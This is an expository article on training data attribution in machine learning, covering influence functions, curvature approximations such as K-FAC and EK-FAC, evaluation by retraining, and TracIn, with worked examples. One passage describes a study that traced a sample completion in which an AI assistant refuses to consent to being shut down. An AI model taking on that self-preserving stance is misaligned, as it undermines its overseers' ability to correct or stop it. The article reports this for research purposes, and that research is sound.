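# Tracing the influence of training examples on model parameters with gradients and curvature

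## What it means for a training example to influence a model

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a machine learning model's parameters or behaviour. An example may be a labelled photograph, a question with its answer or a passage from a web page. The behaviour may be a single misclassification or the probability that a language model assigns to a sentence. Researchers use attribution to find mislabelled data, choose what to train on and trace a model's factual statements to their source.

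Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the study of training data influence to the statistics of linear regression, where one outlier can move the fitted line arbitrarily far from the other points. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions, a tool from that tradition, to neural networks. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list single tokens, groups of examples and whole datasets among the things to which influence can be attributed, but most of the literature deals with individual examples.

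### One step of training

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters (together, $\theta$). The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the network does on an example $z$, and lower is better. The gradient $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small move against the gradient lowers the loss. Training consists of many such moves. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step takes a small set of examples, the batch $B_t$, and averages their gradients:

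$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\sum_{z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Here $|B_t|$ is the number of examples in the batch, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets how far the parameters move. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals during training.

Suppose a model has one parameter, currently equal to 1, and is trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 on a batch of two examples with gradients 4 and −2. The average gradient is 1, so the parameter falls to 0.9. The first example contributed −0.2 to that change and the second +0.1. For a single step of SGD, this arithmetic is enough to attribute the change in the parameters to individual examples.

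The examples' separate effects on the loss do not add up to the effect of the whole step. Attribution always concerns a query, which is the output, loss or behaviour being traced to the data. Suppose the query is a loss equal to $\theta^2$. The step lowers it from 1 to 0.81, a drop of 0.19. The first example alone would have lowered it by 0.36 and the second alone would have raised it by 0.21, for a net drop of 0.15. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) defines influence exactly for training on one example at a time, but finds "no obvious way" to divide a batch's effect on the loss among its members. It therefore treats the loss as a straight line over the length of one step. In the toy case the line has slope 2, so the examples' shares are −0.4 and +0.2. Their sum, −0.2, is close to the true change of −0.19.

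An example's influence is harder to trace across training steps than within a batch. Without the first example, the parameter would have moved to 1.1 instead of 0.9, and training would have computed every later gradient at a different parameter value. Whether that gap closes or persists depends on the curvature of the loss.

### Steep and shallow bowls

The loss over one parameter $\theta$ can be modeled as a bowl with the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}h\theta^2$, where $h$ is the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes as $\theta$ moves. A steep bowl might have $h=10$ and a shallow one $h=0.1$. If two copies of the model start with slightly different values of $\theta$ and both train with a learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the gap between them by $1-0.05h$. The gap halves at every step in the steep bowl, so after ten steps about a thousandth of it is left, compared with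 95% in the shallow bowl.

Curvature also determines how far an extra example moves the point where training converges. If the example adds a constant gradient of 1, the lowest point of the bowl shifts by $1/h$, which is 0.1 in the steep bowl and 10 in the shallow one.

A model with $p$ parameters has a $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives of the loss, the Hessian, which holds the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang describe its inverse as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of one. In directions where the loss on the rest of the data hardly changes, a single example can move the parameters a long way. For a billion parameters the matrix would have $10^{18}$ entries, so every practical method uses some substitute. A network's loss can also have negative curvature in some directions, and a small difference in the parameters along those directions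 grows during training.

### What AdamW carries from step to step

Few large models train with plain SGD. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, describe AdamW as the de facto optimizer of modern training. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced it as a correction to the earlier optimizer Adam. With $g_t$ for the batch gradient, and every operation applied to each parameter separately, the update is:

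$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1})$$

$$v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\hat v_t}}\right)$$

The first moment $m_t$ is a running average of past gradients, and the second moment $v_t$ is a running average of their squares. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero. After $k$ steps, AdamW divides each average by one minus the $k$-th power of its $\beta$. Weight decay, with strength $\lambda$, shrinks every parameter a little at each step, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Loshchilov and Hutter give default values of 0.9 for $\beta_1$ and 0.999 for $\beta_2$. With these values, a gradient's weight falls to a little over a third of its original value after ten steps in the first moment and after a thousand steps in the second.

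The two moments are the optimizer state. A checkpoint without them is enough to run the model, but training resumed from it will drift away from the original run.

The per-example accounting that worked for SGD fails for AdamW because AdamW divides by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$. Suppose the earlier batch, with gradients 4 and −2, is used for the first step of training, and ignore weight decay and $\varepsilon$. The average gradient is 1 and its square is 1, so AdamW lowers the parameter by exactly the learning rate. If we drop the second example but still divide by two, the average and the square root of the second moment both become 2, so the parameter moves by the same amount. The second example therefore had no effect on the parameter at that step, but it changed both moments, which affected later steps.

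### Leaving one example out

The most direct definition of influence compares two trained models. Let $\theta$ stand for the final parameters after training on all the data, and $\theta_{-z}$ for the final parameters after training without example $z$. The leave-one-out effect on the parameters is the difference $\theta_{-z}-\theta$. For a query $f$, any number computed from the model, the effect is approximately the query's gradient times that difference:

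$$f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta) \;\approx\; \nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(\theta_{-z}-\theta)$$

Suppose that removing $z$ raises one parameter by 0.02 and lowers another by 0.01. A query with gradient $(3, 6)$ then changes by $0.06-0.06=0$, while a query with gradient $(3,-6)$ changes by 0.12. If both queries are losses, the example did not affect the first and lowered the second. An example can therefore have a large influence on the parameters and none on the behaviour of interest, so a list of "the most influential examples" means little unless the query is specified. Pruthi and colleagues call examples that lower a query's loss proponents and examples that raise it opponents.

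The definition doesn't specify what else may differ between the two models. A second training run normally starts from new random parameters and reshuffles the data, so its result also differs for reasons unrelated to $z$. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the error of any attribution into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness, which no method can trace to the data. Averaging over many retrainings removes the noise, but the result then describes what the training procedure tends to produce and gives little information about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to fix the starting parameters and the data order, so that the output varies only with the weights on the training examples, as *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also explains.

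Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, had already defined influence through a rerun of this kind. The rerun starts from the same parameters, goes through the same batches, and omits the gradient of $z$ whenever $z$ appears. The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect, as Deng and colleagues (2026) use it, is narrower still. It omits $z$ from the update at one step and keeps everything else in the run, so an example used at three steps has three separate effects.

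Pruthi and colleagues object to measuring influence by leaving one example out when the data contain copies or near copies. If a poem occurs twice in the training text, deleting either copy alone may change the model very little, even though the model learned the poem from both. Hammoudeh and Lowd note more generally that the joint effect of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. A leave-one-out effect near zero is therefore weak evidence that the model learned nothing from an example.

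Retraining a model without each example is also expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open language model with 32 billion parameters, reports that training and evaluating the model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 processors. At $2 per processor-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Leaving out a thousand examples one at a time would occupy the same cluster for 153 years. A thousand examples would also be a tiny fraction of the training data. The initial pretraining alone covered 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would make 5.5 million examples even if each were a million tokens long. Hara and colleagues, working with far smaller models, found one rerun per example demanding at around a hundred examples, and they computed the full set of true effects only for training sets of 200.

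### Checking estimates against a few retrained models

Nobody can measure every leave-one-out effect in a large model, so researchers estimate the effects and check the estimates on a modest number of retrainings. *Datamodels* (2022) set out the underlying task of predicting a model's output from the list of examples in the random subset it was trained on. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) turned this task into the linear datamodeling score (LDS), now the field's standard metric.

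The procedure starts with random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. The researchers train a model on each and record its output on the query. An attribution method has meanwhile given every training example a score, and its prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the examples in it. Suppose there are four examples with scores A = 4, B = 1, C = −2 and D = 0, and four models that each trained on two of them:

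| Examples in the subset | Predicted (sum of scores) | Rank | Actual output | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| B, D | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| C, D | −2 | 4 | 0.1 | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orderings and ignores the underlying values. Without ties, it equals $1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d$ is the difference between a row's two ranks and $n$ is the number of rows. The ranks differ only in the two middle rows, by one each, so the correlation is $1-\frac{12}{60}=0.8$. Identical orderings give 1, reversed orderings give −1, and unrelated orderings give about 0. The LDS is the average of this correlation over many queries.

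Multiplying every score in the example by a thousand would leave the 0.8 unchanged. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that rank correlation in general doesn't measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. Summing the scores is also a limitation, because a sum can't capture the effects of examples that matter only in combination. In one of the paper's comparisons, a model of such interactions reached a rank correlation of 0.697 when it predicted retraining outcomes directly, but an LDS of only 0.358. The LDS also tests the effect of removing a sizeable part of the data rather than a single example.

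Random seeds also distort the score. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared how much the outputs of retrained models vary with the choice of training subset and with the randomness of training. For a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 photographs, training randomness produced 3.43 times as much variance as the choice of subset at the median query. By their formula, a flawless attribution method would score under 0.5 on such a query with one retraining per subset, and under 0.8 with five. An LDS of 0.4 may therefore reflect a poor attribution method or noise from retraining.

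The usual remedy is to retrain more models. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) used 100 subsets and trained several models on each, which limits the test to small models. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and correct for it, which reproduces the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings. A separate correction for the small number of subsets brought the typical error on CIFAR-10 to 3.2% with four subsets, compared with a reference that used 300 subsets.

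### Four views of what must be known about a run

Koh and Liang's influence functions use the final weights, the data and the curvature at those weights to estimate how the final weights would change if one example counted for slightly more or less. Pruthi and colleagues compare the gradient of the training example with the gradient of the query at a series of checkpoints, without using curvature. Hara and colleagues store the batch, learning rate and parameters of every step, then trace how removing an example changes the parameters through all later steps, a procedure known as unrolling. Ilyas and Engstrom replay the training run, including the optimizer state, to compute a metagradient, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) defines as a gradient taken through the entire training procedure.

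Part of the disagreement is about what to estimate, since estimates for the average retrained model and for one particular run can differ and both be right. The rest is about what evidence is needed. Do the final weights retain enough information about when the model saw an example, or is that information only in the training steps? If the steps matter, do a few checkpoints represent them fairly? Must a record of the run include AdamW's two moments, or are the parameters enough? And how many examples can one remove before even an exact derivative stops predicting the result of retraining?

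## The view that the final weights and their curvature are enough

Influence functions need only the final parameters and the training data, not a record of the training run. They come from statistics, where Frank Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) studied the first derivative of an estimator, such as a mean, with respect to the distribution of the data. R. Dennis Cook and Sanford Weisberg brought the idea to regression in 1980, studying how a fitted model changes with the weight on one data point. Cook (1986) wrote that Hampel's curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in regression. Koh and Liang took their formula from Cook and Weisberg.

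### Deriving the formula

Suppose training has found the parameters $\theta$ that minimize $J$, the average loss over $n$ examples. At a minimum the total gradient is zero. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$. The minimum moves to a new point $\theta(\epsilon)$, where the total gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

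This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. The first term changes only because the parameters move, at a rate equal to the Hessian $H$ of $J$ times $d\theta/d\epsilon$. The second term changes by $\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$ as $\epsilon$ grows. It also changes because the parameters move, but $\epsilon$ multiplies that part, so it vanishes at $\epsilon=0$. What remains is:

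$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla\ell(z;\theta) = 0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing $z$ corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$. Multiplying by the query's gradient then gives the estimated effect on the query $f$:

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta) \qquad\qquad f(\theta_{-z})-f(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$$

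The formula is easy to check by hand for the mean of a few numbers, which is the $\theta$ that minimizes the average of $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. This loss has gradient $\theta-x$ and curvature 1. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 have a mean of 4. Removing 10 leaves a mean of 2, so the true change is −2. At $\theta=4$ the gradient for the number 10 is −6, so the formula gives a change of $\tfrac14\times(-6)=-1.5$.

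The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of the loss on all four numbers, although only three remain after the removal. With extra weight $\epsilon$ on the number 10, the exact minimum is $(4+10\epsilon)/(1+\epsilon)$. The influence function follows the tangent to this curve at $\epsilon=0$, where the slope is 6, but the slope rises to almost 11 at $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, which corresponds to removing the 10. For the mean of $n$ numbers, the true change is $n/(n-1)$ times the estimate, so it is a third larger with four numbers and 0.1% larger with a thousand. The factor is the same for every number, so the ranking by influence stays correct.

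The formula also works well for logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss is shaped like a single bowl. Koh and Liang trained one on 55,000 images of handwritten digits and picked the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on a misclassified test image. They retrained the model without each one in turn, and the predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes.

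The inverse Hessian matters even for a simple model. When Koh and Liang left it out of the influence calculation for a classifier that separates 1s from 7s, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize a 7, and every 1 appeared to hurt. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product of two images is never negative either, and the label alone determined the sign of the influence. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful images were 7s.

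### Where the derivation breaks down

Developers usually stop training a neural network before its loss reaches a minimum, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. The total gradient is then not zero, so the derivation's starting equation is false. Retraining is also a questionable standard for such a model. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) point out in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that when an example is removed and training continues, much of the change comes from the extra training.

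The Hessian may also have no inverse. Suppose two parameters affect the output only through their sum. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction. There $h = 0$, and the shift of $1/h$ from the bowl example is undefined. A model with more parameters than its data can determine has many such directions. Where the curvature is negative, the formula still returns a number, but it describes how far a maximum of the loss moves, rather than a minimum.

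Koh and Liang's remedy was damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, so that $H+\lambda I$ replaces $H$ ($I$ is the identity matrix). With $\lambda=0.1$, the shift in the bowl example becomes:

| Curvature $h$ | Undamped shift, $1/h$ | Damped shift, $1/(h+0.1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | undefined | 10 |
| −0.1 | −10 | undefined |
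| −0.3 | −3.3 | −5 |

Damping hardly changes the result along the steep direction and makes it finite along the flat one, but it doesn't fix negative curvature. *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) notes that negative curvature values in real networks are not necessarily small, so a small $\lambda$ may not outweigh them.

The second repair replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. A network turns its parameters into an output $u$, and a loss function $\phi$ scores that output. For one parameter and one output, the chain rule splits the curvature in two:

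$$\frac{d^2\phi}{d\theta^2} = \phi''(u)\left(\frac{du}{d\theta}\right)^2 + \phi'(u)\,\frac{d^2u}{d\theta^2}$$

The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first part, which is never negative for the usual losses, and drops the second. With many parameters it is $G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i$, where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of the outputs on example $i$ and $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs. Adding any positive damping to $G$ makes it invertible.

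Suppose the output is $u=\theta^2$ and the loss is $\tfrac12(u-1)^2$. At $\theta=0.5$ the first part of the curvature is 1 and the second is −1.5, so the true curvature is −0.5, but Gauss-Newton keeps only the first part and gives 1. At $\theta=1$ the output fits its target exactly, so the second part is zero and both the true curvature and Gauss-Newton are 4. The substitution is therefore safest for a network that fits its training examples well. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) argues that the discarded part may contain useful information about curvature earlier in training.

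### The quantity that the repaired formula estimates

With both repairs, the derivative becomes $-(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta)$. It exists for any network, but it often fails to predict the result of retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported this in 2020 and called influence functions in deep learning fragile. Bae and colleagues replied that the estimates are accurate, but for a quantity other than the result of retraining.

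They named the quantity in that question the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped. The PBRF is the parameter setting that solves:

$$\theta(\epsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_i D_i(\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

$D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the output on training example $i$ has moved from its old value. If $y$ is the new output, $y^s$ the old one and $L_i$ the loss as a function of the output, then:

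$$D_i = L_i(y) - L_i(y^s) - \nabla L_i(y^s)^\top(y-y^s)$$

For a squared error $\tfrac12(y-t)^2$, this simplifies to $\tfrac12(y-y^s)^2$ and the target $t$ drops out. The first term of the objective therefore penalizes any change in the model's predictions on its training data, whether or not those predictions were correct. The second term adjusts the weight on $z$, and the third keeps the parameters close to $\theta^s$. At $\epsilon=0$ the solution is $\theta^s$, even if training stopped early, and the curvature there is exactly $G+\lambda I$. Repeating the derivation from this starting point gives the repaired formula.

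In the example of the four numbers, with $\lambda=0.5$, removing 10 changes the true mean by −2 and the PBRF by −1.2. The damped influence estimate is −1. The difference of 0.8 between −2 and −1.2 arises because the PBRF measures a different quantity from the true mean, and the remaining 0.2 is the estimate's error in approximating the PBRF.

Bae and colleagues divided the discrepancy in real networks along the same lines. Three parts come from the change of question:

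- Retraining starts from the original random parameters, while an influence function describes changes near the final ones (the warm-start gap).
- Damping holds the parameters in place (the proximity gap).
- The original training had not converged (the non-convergence gap).

The other two parts are the error from using a linear approximation and the error from inverting the matrix only approximately. Across the neural networks tested, the three gaps outweighed these two errors. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

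They also deleted random training examples one at a time, 20 per network, and compared influence estimates with the changes in test loss. These are the Pearson correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

| Network | Retrained from the original start | Retrained from the final parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
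| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With only twenty deletions, the individual retraining figures are noisy, but they clearly differ from those in the last column. The match with the PBRF is weaker for rankings, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet.

The reply justifies the calculation but no longer answers the original question. The PBRF describes how a finished model would respond to a small perturbation, and it contains no information about when the model saw an example. Two identical passages receive the same score even if the model saw one in the first hour of training and the other in the last, because their gradients at the final parameters are identical. The same formula also gives a score to a passage the model never saw. Bae and colleagues argue that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled or influential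 examples, and it may well be, but it can't be used to reconstruct how an example affected the model during training.

### Inverting the curvature one layer at a time

For a network with $p$ parameters, inverting the curvature matrix directly takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoided this by computing $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per query and then taking its dot product with each training example's gradient. They found $H^{-1}\nabla f$ with LiSSA, an iterative method that needs only products of the matrix with a vector. Each product takes about as much computation as a gradient.

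In one dimension, with curvature $h$ and a starting value of 1, each step of LiSSA multiplies the current value by $1-h$ and adds 1. For $h=0.5$ the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching $1/h=2$. For $h=0.01$ the method needs about 460 steps to come within 1% of $1/h=100$. Klochkov and Liu worked out how to set the step size, batch size and number of steps from the curvature's largest value and its sum over all directions. With a damping of 5, they recommend at least 1,000 steps for Llama-1 and 2,000 for Mistral, both with 7 billion parameters. Their code runs on one machine with four A100 processors, but each query needs its own series of steps.

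Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) instead approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix once and reuses the approximation for every query. It ignores curvature between layers, so it can treat each layer separately. A linear layer multiplies its input $a$, a list of $M$ numbers, by a weight matrix $W$ to produce $P$ outputs. With $M=P=1{,}000$, the layer has a million weights and its block of the curvature matrix has $10^{12}$ entries.

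One example's gradient for $W$ has a simple structure. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, then the gradient for $W$ is $g\,a^\top$, a table of every product of an entry of $g$ and an entry of $a$. For $a=(1,2)$ and $g=(3,-1)$, its rows are $(3,6)$ and $(-1,-2)$. K-FAC uses this structure as follows:

1. Run examples through the model, draw a label for each from the model's own predictions, and compute $a$ and $g$. For the usual language model loss, the average product of gradients with such labels equals the Gauss-Newton matrix. With the real labels it does not.
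2. Average $a\,a^\top$ over the examples to get an $M\times M$ matrix $A$, and average $g\,g^\top$ to get a $P\times P$ matrix $S$.
3. Approximate the layer's curvature by the Kronecker product $A\otimes S$, which consists of every entry of $A$ times every entry of $S$.
4. To apply the inverse to a gradient $V$ with the same shape as $W$, compute $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

In the example, two matrices of a million entries each replace one with a trillion. This reduction relies on the assumption in step 3 that $a$ and $g$ are independent, which can make the curvature estimate wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two examples, one with $a=1$ and $g=2$ and the other with $a=3$ and $g=0$. The true curvature is the average of $a^2g^2$, which is 2. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$, which is 5, by the average of $g^2$, which is 2, and gets 10.

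Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) reduces this error. It puts the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ in the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_S$, then computes $Q_S^\top V Q_A$ to express the gradient along those directions. K-FAC would divide each entry by a product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC instead makes another pass over the data to measure the mean squared gradient $\Lambda_{ij}$ in each direction, and divides by $\Lambda_{ij}+\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the damping term. Multiplying by $Q_S$ on the left and $Q_A^\top$ on the right returns the result to the original coordinates.

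For the single weight above, EK-FAC measures the correct curvature, 2. In a larger layer, it corrects the curvature in each direction but keeps K-FAC's directions, which may be wrong.

Hong and colleagues measured how much each shortcut in approximating the Hessian worsens attributions, using networks small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained the networks on 1,617 images of digits and scored the attributions using about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Better curvature approximations generally gave better scores, and the Hessian and Gauss-Newton matrix scored highest while K-FAC scored lowest. The shortcut that lowered scores the most changed during training. After 10 passes over the data, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton accounted for 72% of the total drop in score. After 1,000 passes it accounted for 5%, and ignoring curvature between layers accounted for 47%.

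These networks had at most about 10,000 weights, and the ordering may not hold for language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested K-FAC on GPT-2-type models, found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction, and left it out.

### Influence functions at 52 billion parameters

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous limit was 300 million. The work, done largely at Anthropic, remains the main demonstration of influence functions on large language models. For each query, they took a prompt and a completion, such as an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, and looked for passages in the pretraining data that would raise the completion's log-probability if added to training.

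The bottleneck was now computing the training gradients rather than the inverse. For each query, computing a gradient for every passage in the pretraining data would have taken as much computation as pretraining. One solution was to keep only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this misses any influence between texts with different vocabulary. The other was to compress the gradients of many queries, hold them in memory, and compute each training gradient once for the whole set. Even so, the search covered only a fraction of the pretraining data.

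For the shutdown query, the 20 most influential passages in an 810-million-parameter model shared short strings of words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query, but were mostly unrelated to its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The next showed a man trying to survive in a desert. Larger models showed the same shift toward abstract similarity in programming, mathematics and cross-language influence.

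Influence was also spread over many passages, which is evidence against the idea that typical outputs are copied from a few sources. A passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. For a query asking who the first president of the United States was, a text that names George Washington before mentioning the office would have almost no influence.

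Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the PBRF but did not settle how well the PBRF describes training. They expected the PBRF to miss large reorganizations inside a network. Their findings therefore describe how the finished models would respond to small changes. Nobody retrained a 52-billion-parameter model to see whether the Hal passage mattered.

The estimates also covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) measured how this restriction affected accuracy in a model with about 1.6 million MLP parameters. It reduced the number of parameters covered by a quarter and lowered accuracy modestly, from 0.612 to 0.523.

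Sindlinger and colleagues later tested, in a controlled experiment, whether top-ranked examples are relevant to the query. They trained GPT-2-type models on data with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions would find those sentences. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. A plausible-looking list of influential passages is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

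### Sampling nearby parameters instead of inverting

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the inverse altogether. They replace the single set of final parameters with a probability distribution that favours parameters with low training loss. The influence of an example is then the rate at which the query's average value over this distribution changes with the example's weight. A standard result from statistical physics turns that rate into a covariance:

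$$\text{BIF}(z,f) = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell(z;\theta),\,f(\theta)\big)$$

If the parameters that have high loss on the example also tend to have high loss on the query, giving the example more weight shifts the distribution away from them and lowers the query's average loss.

The inverse curvature is present implicitly. If the total loss is a bowl with curvature $h$, the distribution has variance $1/h$, so it spreads farther in shallow directions than in steep ones. If the example's loss has slope $a$ and the query has slope $b$, their covariance is $ab/h$, and its negative is the classical influence $-ab/h$. When these losses are curved, the covariance also includes effects that a single Hessian does not capture. The distribution would spread without limit in flat directions, so Kreer and colleagues add a pull toward the final parameters, which has the same form as damping.

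In practice, the method takes many small, noisy gradient steps from the final parameters. It computes the losses on the training examples and queries at each recorded point, then computes the covariances between the training and query losses. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each example or assume a particular type of layer.

In retraining tests on small image classifiers, the method matched EK-FAC but took about five times as long. It did worse than EK-FAC on a fine-tuned language model with 14 million parameters. On the largest models the researchers timed, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but they used only 400 training sequences and 18 queries, too few to spread out the time spent fitting EK-FAC. They did not retrain these models, so the comparison covers only speed.

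The definition of influence here includes the strength of the pull and the amount of noise, and nobody has a principled way to choose either. In the slides for their conference talk, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) listed this among the open problems and said the method currently scales to about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens.

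### Two meanings of "second-order"

Influence functions are often called second-order methods because they use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. But they are first-order in the change to the data, because the estimate is proportional to $\epsilon$. A method that also keeps terms in $\epsilon^2$ is second-order in the change to the data.

For the four numbers, the exact change in the mean is $6\epsilon-6\epsilon^2+6\epsilon^3-\dots$. At $\epsilon=-\tfrac14$, the first term gives −1.5, and adding the squared term gives −1.875, much closer to the true change of −2. With thousands of examples, the squared term hardly matters when one example is removed, but it does matter when a group is removed. Removing both 3 and 10 lowers the mean by 2.5, while their separate influence estimates, +0.25 and −1.5, add up to −1.25, half of the true change.

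Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, derived a correction for groups. It first rescales the remaining examples' weights to keep the total constant, which alone makes the estimate for the mean exact. A squared term accounts for groups whose curvature differs from that of the full data. When they removed half the training data from a logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the estimates' correlation with retraining by more than 55%. For deep networks, neither the first-order nor the second-order version gave good estimates.

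Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, had similar problems with current language models. They used EK-FAC to predict which fine-tuning examples did most to make four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, more or less likely to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted 2.5% of the data or doubled its weight, and retrained with the data order fixed. The effects were unstable and sometimes ran opposite to the prediction. They also tried other weights and found no consistent relation between the size of the change and its effect, so a missing squared term is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

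The influence scores did identify examples that could change the behaviour, even though they failed to predict the effect of removing them. When Luo and colleagues kept the selected questions but rewrote the answers to decline, the models declined more often, and the effect was much larger than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples.

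## The view that comparing gradients is enough

Most of the difficulty in computing an influence function comes from the inverse curvature. Without it, the influence function reduces to the inner product of two gradients, one for the training example and one for the query. Pruthi and colleagues derived the same product for their method, TracIn, by asking how much each training step lowered the query's loss.

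### From a single step to a score

Suppose an SGD step uses a single example $z$, so the parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$. If the step is small, the loss on the query $q$ changes by roughly its gradient times that movement:

$$\ell(q;\theta_{t+1})-\ell(q;\theta_t)\;\approx\;-\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)$$

Training on $z$ lowers the query's loss if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposing directions. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

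TracIn's ideal score for $z$ is the sum of the actual drops in the query's loss over all the steps that used $z$. Each step belongs to one example, so the scores of all the examples add up to the total drop over the run. But computing them requires the query's loss before and after every step, so the researcher would have to choose the query before training. The first-order version replaces each drop with the inner product above, divided by the batch size when a step uses several examples. It still needs the parameters at every step. The practical version, TracInCP, makes do with $k$ saved checkpoints:

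$$\text{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q;\theta_{t_i})\cdot\nabla\ell(z;\theta_{t_i})$$

This assumes that training visits every example exactly once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate, and that the gradients at each visit are the same as those at the next checkpoint.

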